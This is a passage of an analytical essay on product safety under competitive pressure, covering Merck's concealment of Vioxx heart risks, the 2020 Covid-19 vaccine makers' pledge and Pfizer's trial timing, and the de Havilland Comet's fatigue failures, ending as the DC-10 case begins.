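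At least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases since July 2000, more than four months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before Merck's team first submitted it. According to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Merck replied that the three heart attacks came after a cut-off date and did not materially change the conclusions. The shorter count stops at 10 February 2000, but the trial ran until March. In the extra weeks there were three heart attacks on Vioxx and none on naproxen.

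The journal was also slow to act. Its editors had known about the three cases since 2001, when the FDA published fuller data. According to Berman, the journal sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck, for at least $697,000.

### The naproxen explanation

Edward Scolnick, Merck's research chief, saw the results in March 2000. On 9 March he emailed colleagues that the heart problems "are clearly there" and were "mechanism based as we worried it was", meaning they came from the same action on COX-2 that made the drug work. Merck announced the findings on 27 March with a different explanation. It said that naproxen protects the heart much as aspirin does, so the naproxen group had unusually few heart attacks and the Vioxx group had a normal number.

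This hypothesis had some basis, because naproxen does make blood less likely to clot. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether one drug was harmful or the other protective. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist on the FDA's advisory committee, thought in February 2001 that naproxen's protection explained the gap at least in part. Merck also had some evidence from placebo-controlled trials. Its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) cites interim results from September 2000, when two such trials in people with Alzheimer's disease had found no sign that Vioxx promoted clots.

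Naproxen plausibly gave some protection against heart attacks, but that almost certainly could not explain the whole difference between it and Vioxx. Nissen and two colleagues noted in August 2001 that aspirin prevents about 30% of heart attacks in people who have not had one before. To account for a fivefold difference by itself, naproxen would have to prevent 80%. Even at the bottom of the uncertainty range, where the ratio is 1.68, it would have to prevent 40%.

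Merck's scientists knew they had not settled whether naproxen protected the heart. When Reicin looked for evidence that drugs like naproxen did so, the only study she found was of a different painkiller. In January 2001 Scolnick told the chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, that it was "impossible to prove" that naproxen explained the whole gap. In August Morrison called the company's analysis "wishful thinking".

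A large trial against placebo, designed to count heart attacks, would have answered the question. Merck discussed one in 2000 and decided against it. According to internal papers that Berman quotes from the New York Times, Merck saw no "compelling marketing need" for the trial and thought running it would send an unfavorable message about the drug. Gilmartin later said, in PBS's *Merck CEO Ray Gilmartin*, that Merck had started another trial at about the same time because of such questions.

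### What Merck told doctors

Merck had more than 3,000 sales representatives promoting Vioxx to doctors. A month after announcing the VIGOR results, it gave the representatives a folding pamphlet called the Cardiovascular Card. According to the card, patients on Vioxx were one-eighth as likely to die of heart attacks and strokes as patients on older anti-inflammatory drugs. The card left out VIGOR and took its figures from trials done before approval, which were mostly short, used lower doses and were not designed to measure heart risk. An FDA reviewer told Waxman's staff in 2005 that the relevance of those trials to heart safety was "nonexistent".

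On 8 February 2001 the FDA's advisory committee voted that doctors should know about VIGOR's heart findings. The next day Merck told its representatives, in capital letters, not to start discussions about the meeting or the trial. If a doctor asked, they were to say they could not discuss a study that was not on the label, although FDA rules allowed them to discuss safety evidence. Doctors who wrote to Merck for more information received a reply that put the card's reassuring data ahead of VIGOR.

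A training document called "Dodge Ball Vioxx" listed doctors' likely questions about safety with the answer "DODGE!" California Healthline's *Merck Officials Explain Internal Documents Related To Safety Risks of Vioxx* reports that Merck's general counsel, Kenneth Frazier, said it was a game for practicing answers in language the FDA had approved, and that "DODGE!" let a team pass on a question. Frazier may well be right about the game, but his explanation does not account for the February order.

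In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter accusing it of a campaign that "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings", as quoted in BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001). Regulators called a Merck press release that described Vioxx's heart safety as "favorable" "simply incomprehensible".

The FDA wanted a warning on the label too, but the law then required it to agree on the wording with the manufacturer. Merck resisted for about six months. Scolnick called the regulators "bastards" in an email, which he later said he regretted, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Scientist Testifies on Concerns About Vioxx Safety, Pressure from FDA* (2005). The label of April 2002 mentioned the VIGOR heart attacks, but under "precautions" instead of the more serious "warnings", and described their significance as "unknown". Merck failed to get the card's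 data included. Its representatives then used the word "unknown" to answer worried doctors, including in 2003, when research that Merck had funded linked Vioxx to more heart attacks than Celebrex.

The FDA had more leverage over Merck before it approved Vioxx in 1999, when it could have kept the drug off the market. By 2001 it was negotiating a label change with Merck, which profited from each month the old label stayed in place.

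### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Merck got its placebo comparison from APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), a trial testing whether Vioxx stopped growths in the colon from returning. It gave 2,600 people either a placebo or 25 mg of Vioxx a day, half the VIGOR dose, and was due to run for three years. It excluded anyone with a history of heart disease. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, 46 people on Vioxx had serious clotting events, compared with 26 on placebo. The difference appeared only after 18 months. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could no longer explain it.

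The safety board stopped the trial, and Merck contacted the FDA on 27 September 2004. Three days later it withdrew Vioxx worldwide. Gilmartin said Merck could have kept selling the drug with a new label, but that withdrawing it was the responsible course because patients had alternatives, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. Merck's shares fell 27% on the day of the withdrawal.

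Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx is the best evidence in the company's favor. No regulator had ordered it, and the drug had sales of $2.5 billion a year. Some experts thought the withdrawal went too far. Harlan Krumholz, who had testified for patients in two Vioxx trials, said he would have kept the drug available and released all the data. But by the time Merck withdrew Vioxx, it had no argument left against the evidence, which doctors and lawyers were about to see.

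### Why approval and monitoring missed the harm

Merck had tested Vioxx on about 10,000 patients before approval, but most took lower doses for a short time and had little risk of heart disease. The approval trials lasted three to six months (Karha and Topol, 2004, *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*). Fewer than 300 patients had taken the VIGOR dose for more than six months. Over a year, 300 people would have about two heart attacks at VIGOR's Vioxx rate and fewer than one at its naproxen rate, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

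Once a drug is on sale, regulators rely heavily on reports from doctors. This works for rare and sudden reactions, since a doctor who sees an unusual liver failure will suspect the new pill. But a heart attack in a 74-year-old who has taken a painkiller for a year looks like any other heart attack. If a drug doubles the risk, half the heart attacks among its users would have happened anyway, and doctors cannot tell which ones by examining the patients.

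Medical records from many patients can reveal a drug's harm even when no individual case does. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, searched British records for 3,218 users of Vioxx (rofecoxib) who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They first compared each patient's Vioxx use in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier periods, which cancels out fixed differences between people, such as sex or family history. This method showed a clear signal within the first two years of sales, by May 2001. A more conventional method, which matched these patients with similar ones who had no such event, needed three years. The first method can exaggerate risk while a drug's use is growing, and the researchers had the advantage of knowing which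 drug and which diseases to look at. Even so, regulators could probably have detected the danger well before 2004.

Estimates of the total harm vary widely. Berman cites a 2004 news report of an FDA analysis that linked Vioxx to 27,785 heart attacks and deaths. David Graham, an FDA drug safety official, told the US Senate that Vioxx had caused heart attacks or strokes in 88,000 to 139,000 Americans, and that 30% to 40% of them had probably died. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, which comes from applying the APPROVe rate of 16 per 1,000 to all 80 million users. That is surely too high, because most users took the drug for much less time than the APPROVe patients. Any estimate also depends on what patients would have taken instead. Alan Silman, a rheumatologist who sat on VIGOR's safety board, argues that nobody has shown Vioxx to be worse for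 the heart than diclofenac, an older painkiller still on sale.

### What delay did to the incentive

In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm can profit from cheating if it stays hidden for long enough, and Merck's customers were slow to find out. Vioxx sales stayed strong for four years after the VIGOR trial, even though its main result was public, because doctors had heard a reassuring explanation and could not check it against their own patients.

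The legal penalty came even later, in November 2007, when Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits without admitting fault. Discounted at 5% a year, that payment was worth about $3.4 billion in March 2000, when Merck first saw the VIGOR results, or less than a year and a half of sales at the 2003 level. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the drug's total revenue was about $11 billion and the litigation cost nearly $6 billion, including a $950 million settlement with the US government in 2011. Not all of that revenue was profit, and Merck also lost years of future sales. But nobody deciding about the label in 2001 could have been sure that Merck would face a large penalty.

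Delay also makes it easier for people inside a company to believe what suits them. A cheating firm in the model knows that its goods are bad, whereas Merck's staff had an ambiguous trial, a respectable theory and no visible victims. Merck's board commissioned a review, paid for by the company, from John Martin, a former federal judge, who concluded in 2006 that executives had acted in good faith. Berman concluded from the emails that the company had deliberately obscured the risk. Krumholz, despite his work for plaintiffs, was closer to Martin about motives. He found nobody in the emails he read who meant to harm patients, and he called it a story about "human nature" rather than a bad company.

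It is easier to believe that Merck's scientists acted in good faith in the spring of 2000 than that the company did in its sales instructions of 2001. Those instructions told representatives not to bring up the heart attacks. A company that believed the naproxen theory could have told doctors about the heart attacks and then argued for the theory.

### The race with Celebrex

Merck was in a close race with Celebrex, and some of its worst decisions involved that rival. It paid representatives $2,000 bonuses for reaching market shares of 51%, 55% and 61%. It turned down the heart safety trial while competition with Celebrex was heated. In a May 2000 bulletin, it coached representatives on what to say when a competitor told doctors that Vioxx caused more heart attacks than Celebrex. The race therefore also helped spread accurate information, because the competitor had a reason to publicize Merck's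 problem.

Celebrex's makers also published selectively. They reported six months of data from their large stomach safety trial in a medical journal, two months before VIGOR was published. Karha and Topol point out that the advantage over the older drugs disappeared over twelve months.

Yet a company with no rival would have had most of the same reasons to keep quiet about heart risks. A heart warning would have sent patients back to naproxen, a cheap, older painkiller. The worries about trial design date from 1996 and 1997, before Vioxx or Celebrex was on sale, and Merck was still telling its representatives in 2003 not to raise new heart studies, when Vioxx had been a success for years. There is also no good evidence that Merck cut its testing short to catch up with Celebrex, which reached the market about five months earlier. The failures came after release, when Merck had income from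 Vioxx to protect.

Merck's motive was most likely ordinary profit, strengthened by the race. A warning on Vioxx alone would have sent some patients to older drugs and others to a near-identical product with no such warning. Race models predict trouble when a firm can still win or lose, and Merck's position in 2000 and 2001 fits that. It also fits the simpler prediction that a firm will resist bad news about any product that earns it billions.

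Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx also set back the rival drug Celebrex. Regulators reviewed the whole class of drugs, and doctors in England wrote about 800,000 prescriptions for Celebrex in 2005, down from more than 2.5 million in 2004.

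## The Covid-19 vaccine makers' safety pledge of 2020

On 8 September 2020 the chief executives of nine drug companies, most of them competitors, jointly promised not to seek approval for a Covid-19 vaccine until a large trial had shown that it worked and was safe. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech were two months from becoming the first of the nine to show that their vaccine worked. They kept the promise, even though President Trump wanted a vaccine sooner.

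### Pressure for a vaccine before the election

In early September it was still unclear which firm would finish first. The analytics firm Airfinity, cited by Fortune (2020), expected the first trial results from AstraZeneca around 19 September, Pfizer around 8 October and Moderna around 23 October. All three dates fell before the US presidential election on 3 November, and President Donald Trump told reporters on 7 September that a vaccine might arrive "before a special date".

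The FDA can grant an emergency use authorization, which lets doctors use a product before full approval, and it had recently granted two on thin evidence. In March it authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug Trump was promoting, and it withdrew the authorization in June. On 23 August, the day before the Republican convention, it authorized blood plasma from recovered patients. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, claimed that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick people, and had to correct himself the next day. A week later he said the agency might not wait for full trial results before authorizing a vaccine.

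Public trust was falling. *Covid-19: Pharma companies promise not to bow to political pressure* (Dyer, 2020) cites a poll in which 78% of Americans worried that politics was driving vaccine approval. In a CBS News poll quoted in Medika Life's *This Is Why We Should NEVER Rush A Vaccine To Market*, the share of voters who would take a free vaccine as soon as possible fell from 32% in late July to 21%.

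### What the nine companies promised

The signers headed AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi. According to the text on Pfizer's website, they pledged to:

1. make the safety of vaccinated people their top priority;
2. keep to high scientific and ethical standards in trials and manufacturing;
3. apply for approval or emergency authorization only after showing safety and efficacy in a phase 3 trial that met the requirements of regulators such as the FDA;
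4. work toward a sufficient supply and range of vaccines, including ones suitable for use worldwide.

Only the third clause of the pledge described an action that outsiders could check. Phase 3 is the last and largest stage of testing, in which thousands of volunteers receive either the product or a placebo.

The pledge allowed a company to apply before its trial had finished, and Pfizer expected results in October from a trial due to reach its main completion date in April 2021. In *Drugmakers, FDA try to build public confidence in COVID vaccine decisions* (Mezher, 2020), the cardiologist Eric Topol said the companies should have ruled out any application before their trials ended as planned. Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School noted that they had not described what kind of phase 3 trial would qualify. The companies also did not promise to publish their data. Only three companies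 had started a phase 3 trial in the United States, so most of the signers had nothing to submit that autumn.

### When to look at the results

A vaccine trial gives half its volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then waits for some of them to catch the disease in daily life. Neither the volunteers nor the company knows who received which. Efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevents. If 100 people in the placebo group and 10 in an equally large vaccine group catch the disease, efficacy is 90%.

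Reaching the final case count can take months, so an independent committee checks the data at a few points fixed in advance, called interim analyses. A small number of cases can produce a lopsided result by luck, so the vaccine has to show higher efficacy to pass an early analysis than a late one. Pfizer planned interim analyses at 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases and a final analysis at 164. The magazine Science reported three of the efficacy thresholds, and the case numbers in the last column follow from them.

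| Cases in the trial | Efficacy needed | Most cases allowed among the vaccinated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 76.9% | 6 |
| 120 | 58.8% | 35 |
| 164 | 52.3% | 53 |

Pfizer planned its first interim analysis at 32 Covid-19 cases, which a useless vaccine would pass only about once in 3,700 trials. Critics accepted that the analysis might be statistically valid, but thought 32 cases were too few to judge a product that billions of people might take. So few cases could show almost nothing about severe disease or protection in older people. Several other developers planned their first analysis at about 50 cases, so the earlier analysis also gave Pfizer a good chance of reporting first.

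The FDA strongly recommended waiting for 62 confirmed cases instead of 32 before analyzing the results, according to Kathrin Jansen, Pfizer's head of vaccine research. In mid-October the trial had not yet confirmed 32 cases, but the epidemic was surging, and new cases among the volunteers rose from one or two a day to ten or more. Waiting for 62 would now take only a few extra days, and it would reduce the risk that a mediocre vaccine would look useless by chance.

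Pfizer and BioNTech needed the FDA to approve the change to their trial plan before their laboratory confirmed a 32nd case. Otherwise the old plan would have obliged them to report the result to the FDA, and securities rules might have obliged them to publish it. So in late October they stored volunteers' nasal swabs instead of testing them. STAT's *Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech is strongly effective* (2020) reports that the FDA knew about this. The agency approved the change on 3 November, election day, and testing resumed the next day. By the time the laboratory had caught up, there were 94 cases. The independent committee met on 8 November, and the companies announced the next morning that the vaccine was more than 90% effective.

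### The two-month rule

To apply, a manufacturer needed safety data as well as proof that its vaccine worked. In the summer the FDA had told manufacturers informally that it wanted the safety data to cover a median of two months after the last dose, meaning at least half the volunteers had to be two months past it. Two senior FDA vaccine officials, Marion Gruber and Philip Krause, explained why in an article summarized in BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing* (2020). Harmful reactions to vaccines generally start within six weeks, and two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last.

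This made an application before the election practically impossible for Pfizer. Its trial began on 27 July and gave volunteers two doses three weeks apart. To apply by 3 November, the company would have had to give half its volunteers their first dose by 13 August, 17 days after the trial began. Moderna expected to have enough safety data on 25 November.

The FDA sent its formal guidance to the White House in September. Hahn later told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led House panel, that several White House officials had objected to the two-month standard, including Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff. Trump called the plan "a political move". On 6 October, after weeks of delay, the FDA put the standard in an appendix to briefing papers for its outside advisers without asking the White House for approval. Meadows then phoned Hahn and told him the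 formal guidance could go out.

Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, sided with the FDA that day. In a tweet quoted in The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*, he wrote that Pfizer had never discussed the guidelines with the White House and never would. On 16 October he published an open letter listing three conditions for applying: proof of efficacy, two months of safety data on half the volunteers, and evidence of consistent manufacturing. He expected to meet them in the third week of November.

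The pledge allowed companies to apply on interim results, but Pfizer had reached its planned final case count by the time it applied on 20 November. Its trial of about 43,500 people had 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95.0%, with an uncertainty range of 90.3% to 97.6%. Wollersheim (2020) presented these results to the FDA's advisers in *FDA Review of Efficacy and Safety of Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 Vaccine*.

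Pfizer's safety data met the two-month standard on a slightly generous count that left out people who enrolled after 9 October. The median follow-up was two months for the 37,586 people enrolled by then, but less for the whole trial, which Pfizer had enlarged from 30,000 people to about 44,000. The FDA accepted this and authorized the vaccine on 11 December, nine days after Britain did. Earlier that day, according to press reports that the Select Subcommittee cites, Meadows had told Hahn to resign if the authorization did not come by nightfall.

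### Did Pfizer delay its results until after the election?

As soon as the news came out, Trump accused Pfizer of holding it back. The claim resurfaced in 2025, when it emerged that GSK had told federal prosecutors in New York about remarks by Philip Dormitzer, a former Pfizer vaccine scientist who had moved to GSK in 2021. According to GSK's account, described in Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data*, Dormitzer was visibly upset when he asked a human resources employee for a transfer to Canada shortly after Trump won the 2024 election, because he feared an investigation. GSK said that when asked why, he answered with something like "it wasn't a coincidence, the timing of the vaccine".

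A letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2025) adds that Dormitzer then spoke three times to a senior GSK legal executive. By GSK's account, he said that the three most senior people in Pfizer's research division had been involved in a decision to slow testing so that it would not finish before the 2020 election. GSK said he made clear that nobody had hidden completed results.

That description closely matches Pfizer's storing of swabs, which the company had made public itself. William Gruber, who ran its vaccine trials, told reporters about the pause on the day of the announcement. STAT concluded at the time that the data would probably have arrived in October under the original plan. On 27 October Bourla said the trial had not reached 32 cases, but with ten or more new cases a day it would soon have done so. The pause therefore probably delayed the good news until after election day.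 It did not delay the vaccine, because Pfizer still had to wait for the safety data.

The new part of GSK's account is the political motive, and the only evidence for it is weak: what employees of a rival company remember Dormitzer saying. Dormitzer told Fierce Pharma that he and his colleagues had done "everything we could" to reach the FDA at the first possible moment. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn't Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025), he called the accusation a "false conspiracy theory" in a July 2025 letter to the committee. Pfizer and BioNTech had also denied in 2020 that politics played any part. The FDA's request and the rise in cases are enough to explain the change of plan.

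A milder version, in which Pfizer's managers wanted to stay out of the election rather than decide it, is harder to rule out. Outside experts were pressing the company in October 2020 not to rush, and its managers may have been relieved to avoid an announcement days before the vote. The committee subpoenaed Dormitzer to testify on 22 July 2025. Neither its inquiry nor the prosecutors' appears to have produced a public finding since.

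### Why the promise held

The pledge by itself probably changed little. Three weeks after signing it, Bourla was still forecasting a result in October, from a plan whose first analysis was due at 32 cases. The date moved because of the FDA's two-month standard, which the agency had told companies about before they signed.

But the FDA was in a weak position that autumn. Its guidance, *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020), is labeled as nonbinding recommendations. The White House had blocked it for weeks, and Hahn later argued for a more independent agency because others in government could reverse its scientific decisions. A company that applied in October with early results would have had powerful supporters in Washington, but no company applied that early. Bourla's public support also made it harder for the White House to portray the standard as an obstacle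 that only bureaucrats wanted. The FDA was the main reason the companies kept their promise, but the companies also helped the FDA maintain its standard.

They had a commercial reason to do so, because a vaccine goes to healthy people, who can refuse it. A group of health experts made this argument in a letter urging Pfizer to wait until at least late November, published by Penn LDI (2020), a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Klein and Leffler's model predicts the same behavior from any firm that depends on repeat customers. Pfizer's first sales did not depend on public enthusiasm, however, because the US government had agreed in July to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses once the FDA authorized the vaccine. Distrust would have hurt Pfizer later, by reducing further orders and sales of its other vaccines.

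The race models predict that safety falls when rivals are close, as Pfizer and Moderna were. Moderna reported 94.5% efficacy a week after Pfizer's announcement, according to The Scientist's *Pfizer's COVID-19 Vaccine 90 Percent Effective*. But cutting safety was less attractive in this race, partly because the two-month standard applied to everyone. A company that skipped the wait would probably have gained nothing. Coming first also brought only a modest advantage. *Pfizer and BioNTech take the lead* (Langreth, Kresge and Griffin, 2020) reports that Pfizer and BioNTech expected to make 1.3 billion doses by the end of 2021, enough for 650 million people. Most of the world would need someone else's vaccine, so this was not a winner-take-most market. Pfizer did race where the rules allowed it, as its plan to look at 32 cases suggests.

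Russia's conduct shows how a developer could behave without these restraints. In August 2020 it registered Sputnik V, developed by a state institute, after trials on 76 people and before phase 3 had begun. The government owned the developer, ran the regulator and wanted the prestige of being first. Later trial results put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6%, but by the end of 2021 neither the World Health Organization nor the European Union's regulator had authorized it. Russia also lacked an independent regulator, so the comparison does not show how much difference the pledge made.

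### Joint promises among rivals

A firm that alone promises to wait may lose to a rival. If all the leading firms make the same promise, each has less to fear from keeping it, provided it would soon find out if another broke it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms keep racing because they are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. The vaccine makers tied their promise to an application for authorization, which a company can hardly keep secret, since investors want to know about it and the FDA's advisers discuss it in public. Merck's general commitment to patient safety in the Vioxx years included no comparable way to check whether the company was keeping it.

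Signing together also gave the companies political cover. If the White House had pressed one of them to apply early, its chief executive could have pointed to the eight others that had made the same promise, and Trump would have found it harder to single out one company for refusing. The companies were also protecting a partly shared reputation, because a dangerous Covid-19 vaccine from any of them would have made people warier of the others.

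The signers set no penalty for breaking the promise and appointed nobody to check it. They also relied on regulators' standard instead of setting their own. This was sensible in one respect, because competition authorities may be more suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back products than of rivals who agree only to meet a public standard. But it made the promise only as strict as the FDA's requirements. If the White House had succeeded in getting the FDA to drop its requirement for two months of safety follow-up, a company could have applied in October with a few weeks of safety data and still said, fairly plausibly, that it had kept the promise.

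## Airliners: the Comet, the DC-10 and the 737 MAX

A government must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can carry passengers in it, so aircraft makers, like vaccine makers, face an outside check before release. But no regulator has enough engineers to test a whole airliner itself, and most rely heavily on the maker's own tests and staff. In three well-documented cases, certified aircraft went into service with a fatal design fault. The British company de Havilland was years ahead of its rivals when its Comet became the first jet airliner in 1952. The American company McDonnell Douglas was level with Lockheed when its DC-10 entered service in 1971. Boeing was behind Airbus when it launched the 737 MAX in 2011. Each company had given the same basic assurance that its aircraft met the published rules and that it would correct any dangerous fault it found.

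### A cabin that stretched on every flight

De Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946. The state-owned British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) signed up for it four months later, two and a half years before a prototype flew. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's accident history, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, the rival Avro Jetliner first flew only two weeks after the Comet but never went into production. The Comet started carrying passengers on 2 May 1952, more than six years before Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707.

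To carry a useful load far enough on jet engines, the Comet had to be light and cruise above 35,000 feet, twice the height of other airliners. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the aircraft kept its cabin at the pressure found at 8,000 feet. The pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air reached about 8.25 pounds per square inch, roughly 50% more than usual.

Each flight inflated and deflated the cabin, and this cycle causes metal fatigue. A sheet of metal can hold a steady load for years and still break under a smaller load that comes and goes thousands of times. A tiny crack forms where the stress (the force per square inch of metal) is highest, and it grows with each cycle until the metal around it gives way. The higher the stress, the fewer cycles this takes. Cracks tend to start beside windows and hatches, where the skin also carries the load that the missing metal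 would have carried. A tight corner concentrates that load in a very small area.

### Tests beyond the rules

British rules required a cabin to withstand 1.33 *P* without permanent damage, where *P* is the pressure difference in normal flight, and to be designed for 2 *P*. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for 2.5 *P* and tested it to 2 *P*. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), from the public inquiry led by the judge Lord Cohen after the Comet crashes, describes these tests. The company built two sections of cabin, each about 25 feet long. It pressurized the front section some 30 times to between *P* and 2 *P*, and another 2,000 times to slightly more than *P*.

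De Havilland's engineers believed that a cabin undamaged by twice its working pressure would never fail through fatigue at working pressure. The Air Registration Board, which vetted civil aircraft for the British government, agreed. Doubts arose only in mid-1952, when the Comet was already in service. Robert Harper, de Havilland's chief structural engineer, came across the problem on a committee on military transport aircraft. In June 1953 the Board proposed that makers should pressurize a cabin 15,000 times, to somewhat more than working pressure, to show that it would last.

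In July, without waiting for the proposal to become a rule, De Havilland began repeatedly pressurizing the front test section to *P*. In September, after about 18,000 cycles, the section's skin cracked at the corner of a window. The company had designed the Comet to last 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800. De Havilland concluded that the cabin was safe by a wide margin.

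### Why the fatigue test misled

In 1953 de Havilland tested a fuselage section that it had already pressurized to twice the working pressure, and this had made the section stronger than any Comet in service.

De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, less than half of the 65,000 that would break the metal. It did not calculate the peak stress at the edge, because it trusted tests more than calculations. Government scientists later put that peak at about 43,000. At twice the normal cabin pressure it should have been 86,000, enough to tear the skin, but the test section had survived because the aluminum alloy could stretch slightly without breaking, which passed some of the load to the metal around it.

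A simplified example shows how this affected the later test. Suppose the metal at the corner starts to stretch permanently at a stress of 60,000. At 2 *P* the stress there stops at 60,000 instead of rising to 86,000. When the pressure comes off, the stress falls by the full 86,000, so the surrounding metal leaves the corner compressed at 26,000. The next time the cabin reaches *P*, the stress rises by 43,000 from there and peaks at only 17,000. In a new Comet, which had never been near 2 *P*, the stress reached 43,000 on every flight.

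Harper told the inquiry he had known that an earlier overload might lengthen the section's life. He had judged the margin large enough to cover this, since 18,000 cycles was more than 20 times what any Comet had flown. In 1954 the government tested a cabin that had not been overloaded, and it lasted about 3,060 cycles, a sixth as many.

Under high stress, the strongest cabin built to a given set of drawings can last at least nine times as long as the weakest, and one test cannot show where a particular cabin falls in that range. So even taken at face value, a single test result of 18,000 could not guarantee 10,000 flights for every Comet. If the tested section was one of the strongest, the result would have guaranteed only about 2,000. The section's open end was also closed with a stiff bulkhead near the windows, which changed the stresses around them.

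### Elba and the return to service

A Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta on 2 May 1953, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court blamed the storm or the pilot's handling of it, and Cohen later saw no good reason to doubt that finding.

On 10 January 1954 another Comet disintegrated in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, about 20 minutes after leaving Rome, killing all 35 people on board. BOAC stopped its Comet flights the next day without being ordered to. It set up a committee led by one of its engineering managers, Charles Abell, with members from BOAC, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board.

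The committee listed everything it could think of that might have destroyed the aircraft, including vibrating control surfaces, engine fires, gusts, faulty controls and fatigue in the wings. It then had the whole fleet modified to guard against each one, which included fitting steel plates around the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, although no blade had ever failed. It thought fire was the most likely cause. It considered fatigue less likely in the cabin than in the wings, because gusts load the wings far more often than pressure loads the cabin. De Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 cycles had shown that the cabin was safe from fatigue.

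Lord Brabazon, the Air Registration Board's chairman, told the minister that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, admitted that nobody had found a cause and recommended resuming flights anyway. Comets went back into service on 23 March, ten weeks after the crash.

On 8 April, 16 days later, a third Comet broke up near Naples, again while climbing out of Rome and at a similar height. The crash killed 21 people. BOAC grounded the fleet at once, and this time the government withdrew the Comet's certificate.

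### The water tank

The government gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research center at Farnborough. The center's director, Arnold Hall, decided on 18 April to test a whole cabin to destruction. His staff put a Comet that had already made 1,230 flights into a tank and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. They pumped extra water into the cabin and let it out again, while jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. A cabin full of compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb, but water hardly compresses, so a burst would do little damage and leave the evidence intact.

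On 24 June, after the equivalent of 1,830 more flights and 3,060 in all, the cabin split from the corner of an escape hatch. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples one 900, both well within the range to be expected from that test result. Hall's team worked out where pieces of a bursting cabin would have fallen and moved the search off Elba to that area. An Italian fishing boat then brought up a piece of the roof with signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole, at the corner of a small window that covered a radio antenna.

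The Comet's problem was high stress around its openings in general, including the passenger windows. Popular accounts blame the square passenger windows, but *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017), by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, points out that neither known failure began at one.

### Haste or ignorance?

The Comet's faulty design came from ignorance, and Cohen blamed nobody. De Havilland had done more than the rules required, and its regulator shared its mistaken belief about fatigue. The company began a new test within weeks of the Board's proposal. One would expect this conduct from a leader that uses part of its lead to improve safety.

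Reusing the old test section is harder to excuse, because Harper knew of the risk. A new section would have taken time and money, though no rival was close enough for the delay to matter. Given what he knew, the shortcut was still reasonable, and the inquiry agreed. According to the FAA, new British rules in 1956 banned it by requiring a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

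Putting the Comet back into service after Elba looks more like haste. The committee thought an engine fire was the most likely cause, but the engines from the wreck reached de Havilland's engine company only on 21 March, two days before flights resumed. Most of the aircraft was still on the seabed. Cohen excused the decision on the grounds that no country then grounded a whole type after one unexplained crash, and that in March nobody expected to recover much more wreckage. Those are good reasons not to blame anyone, but they don't show that the decision was wise. Hall's test took 67 days from his decision to the burst, slightly less than the 71 days the Comets had stood idle after Elba.

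It is unclear how much competition had to do with it. BOAC's fleet was idle, and de Havilland was losing its lead to Boeing, which flew its own jet prototype that July. But the inquiry heard no suggestion that anyone had knowingly taken an unnecessary risk. The misleading test is probably enough to explain why capable engineers left the cabin off their list of possible causes.

Being first was part of de Havilland's problem. No other firm had flown a jet airliner for thousands of hours, so it had nobody else's accidents to learn from. Its rivals could learn from the Comet's. De Havilland published its findings, and Boeing designed the 707 so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load. An improved Comet opened the first transatlantic jet service on 4 October 1958, and the 707 followed on 26 October. De Havilland's lead had shrunk from six years to 22 days. In the model of Choi and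 colleagues, some firms plan to let a rival test their product for them. Boeing had not planned this, but it got the same benefit.

### Two nearly identical aircraft

The DC-10 had no such lead. It competed with Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, another wide-bodied aircraft with three engines, built for the same routes and offered to the same airlines. The DC-10 first flew in August 1970 and the L-1011 in November. The DC-10 entered service in August 1971, eight months before the L-1011. According to the FAA, many people in the industry thought the market could not support both aircraft and Boeing's larger 747, and a maker hoping to dominate it had to avoid problems that made its aircraft harder to sell.

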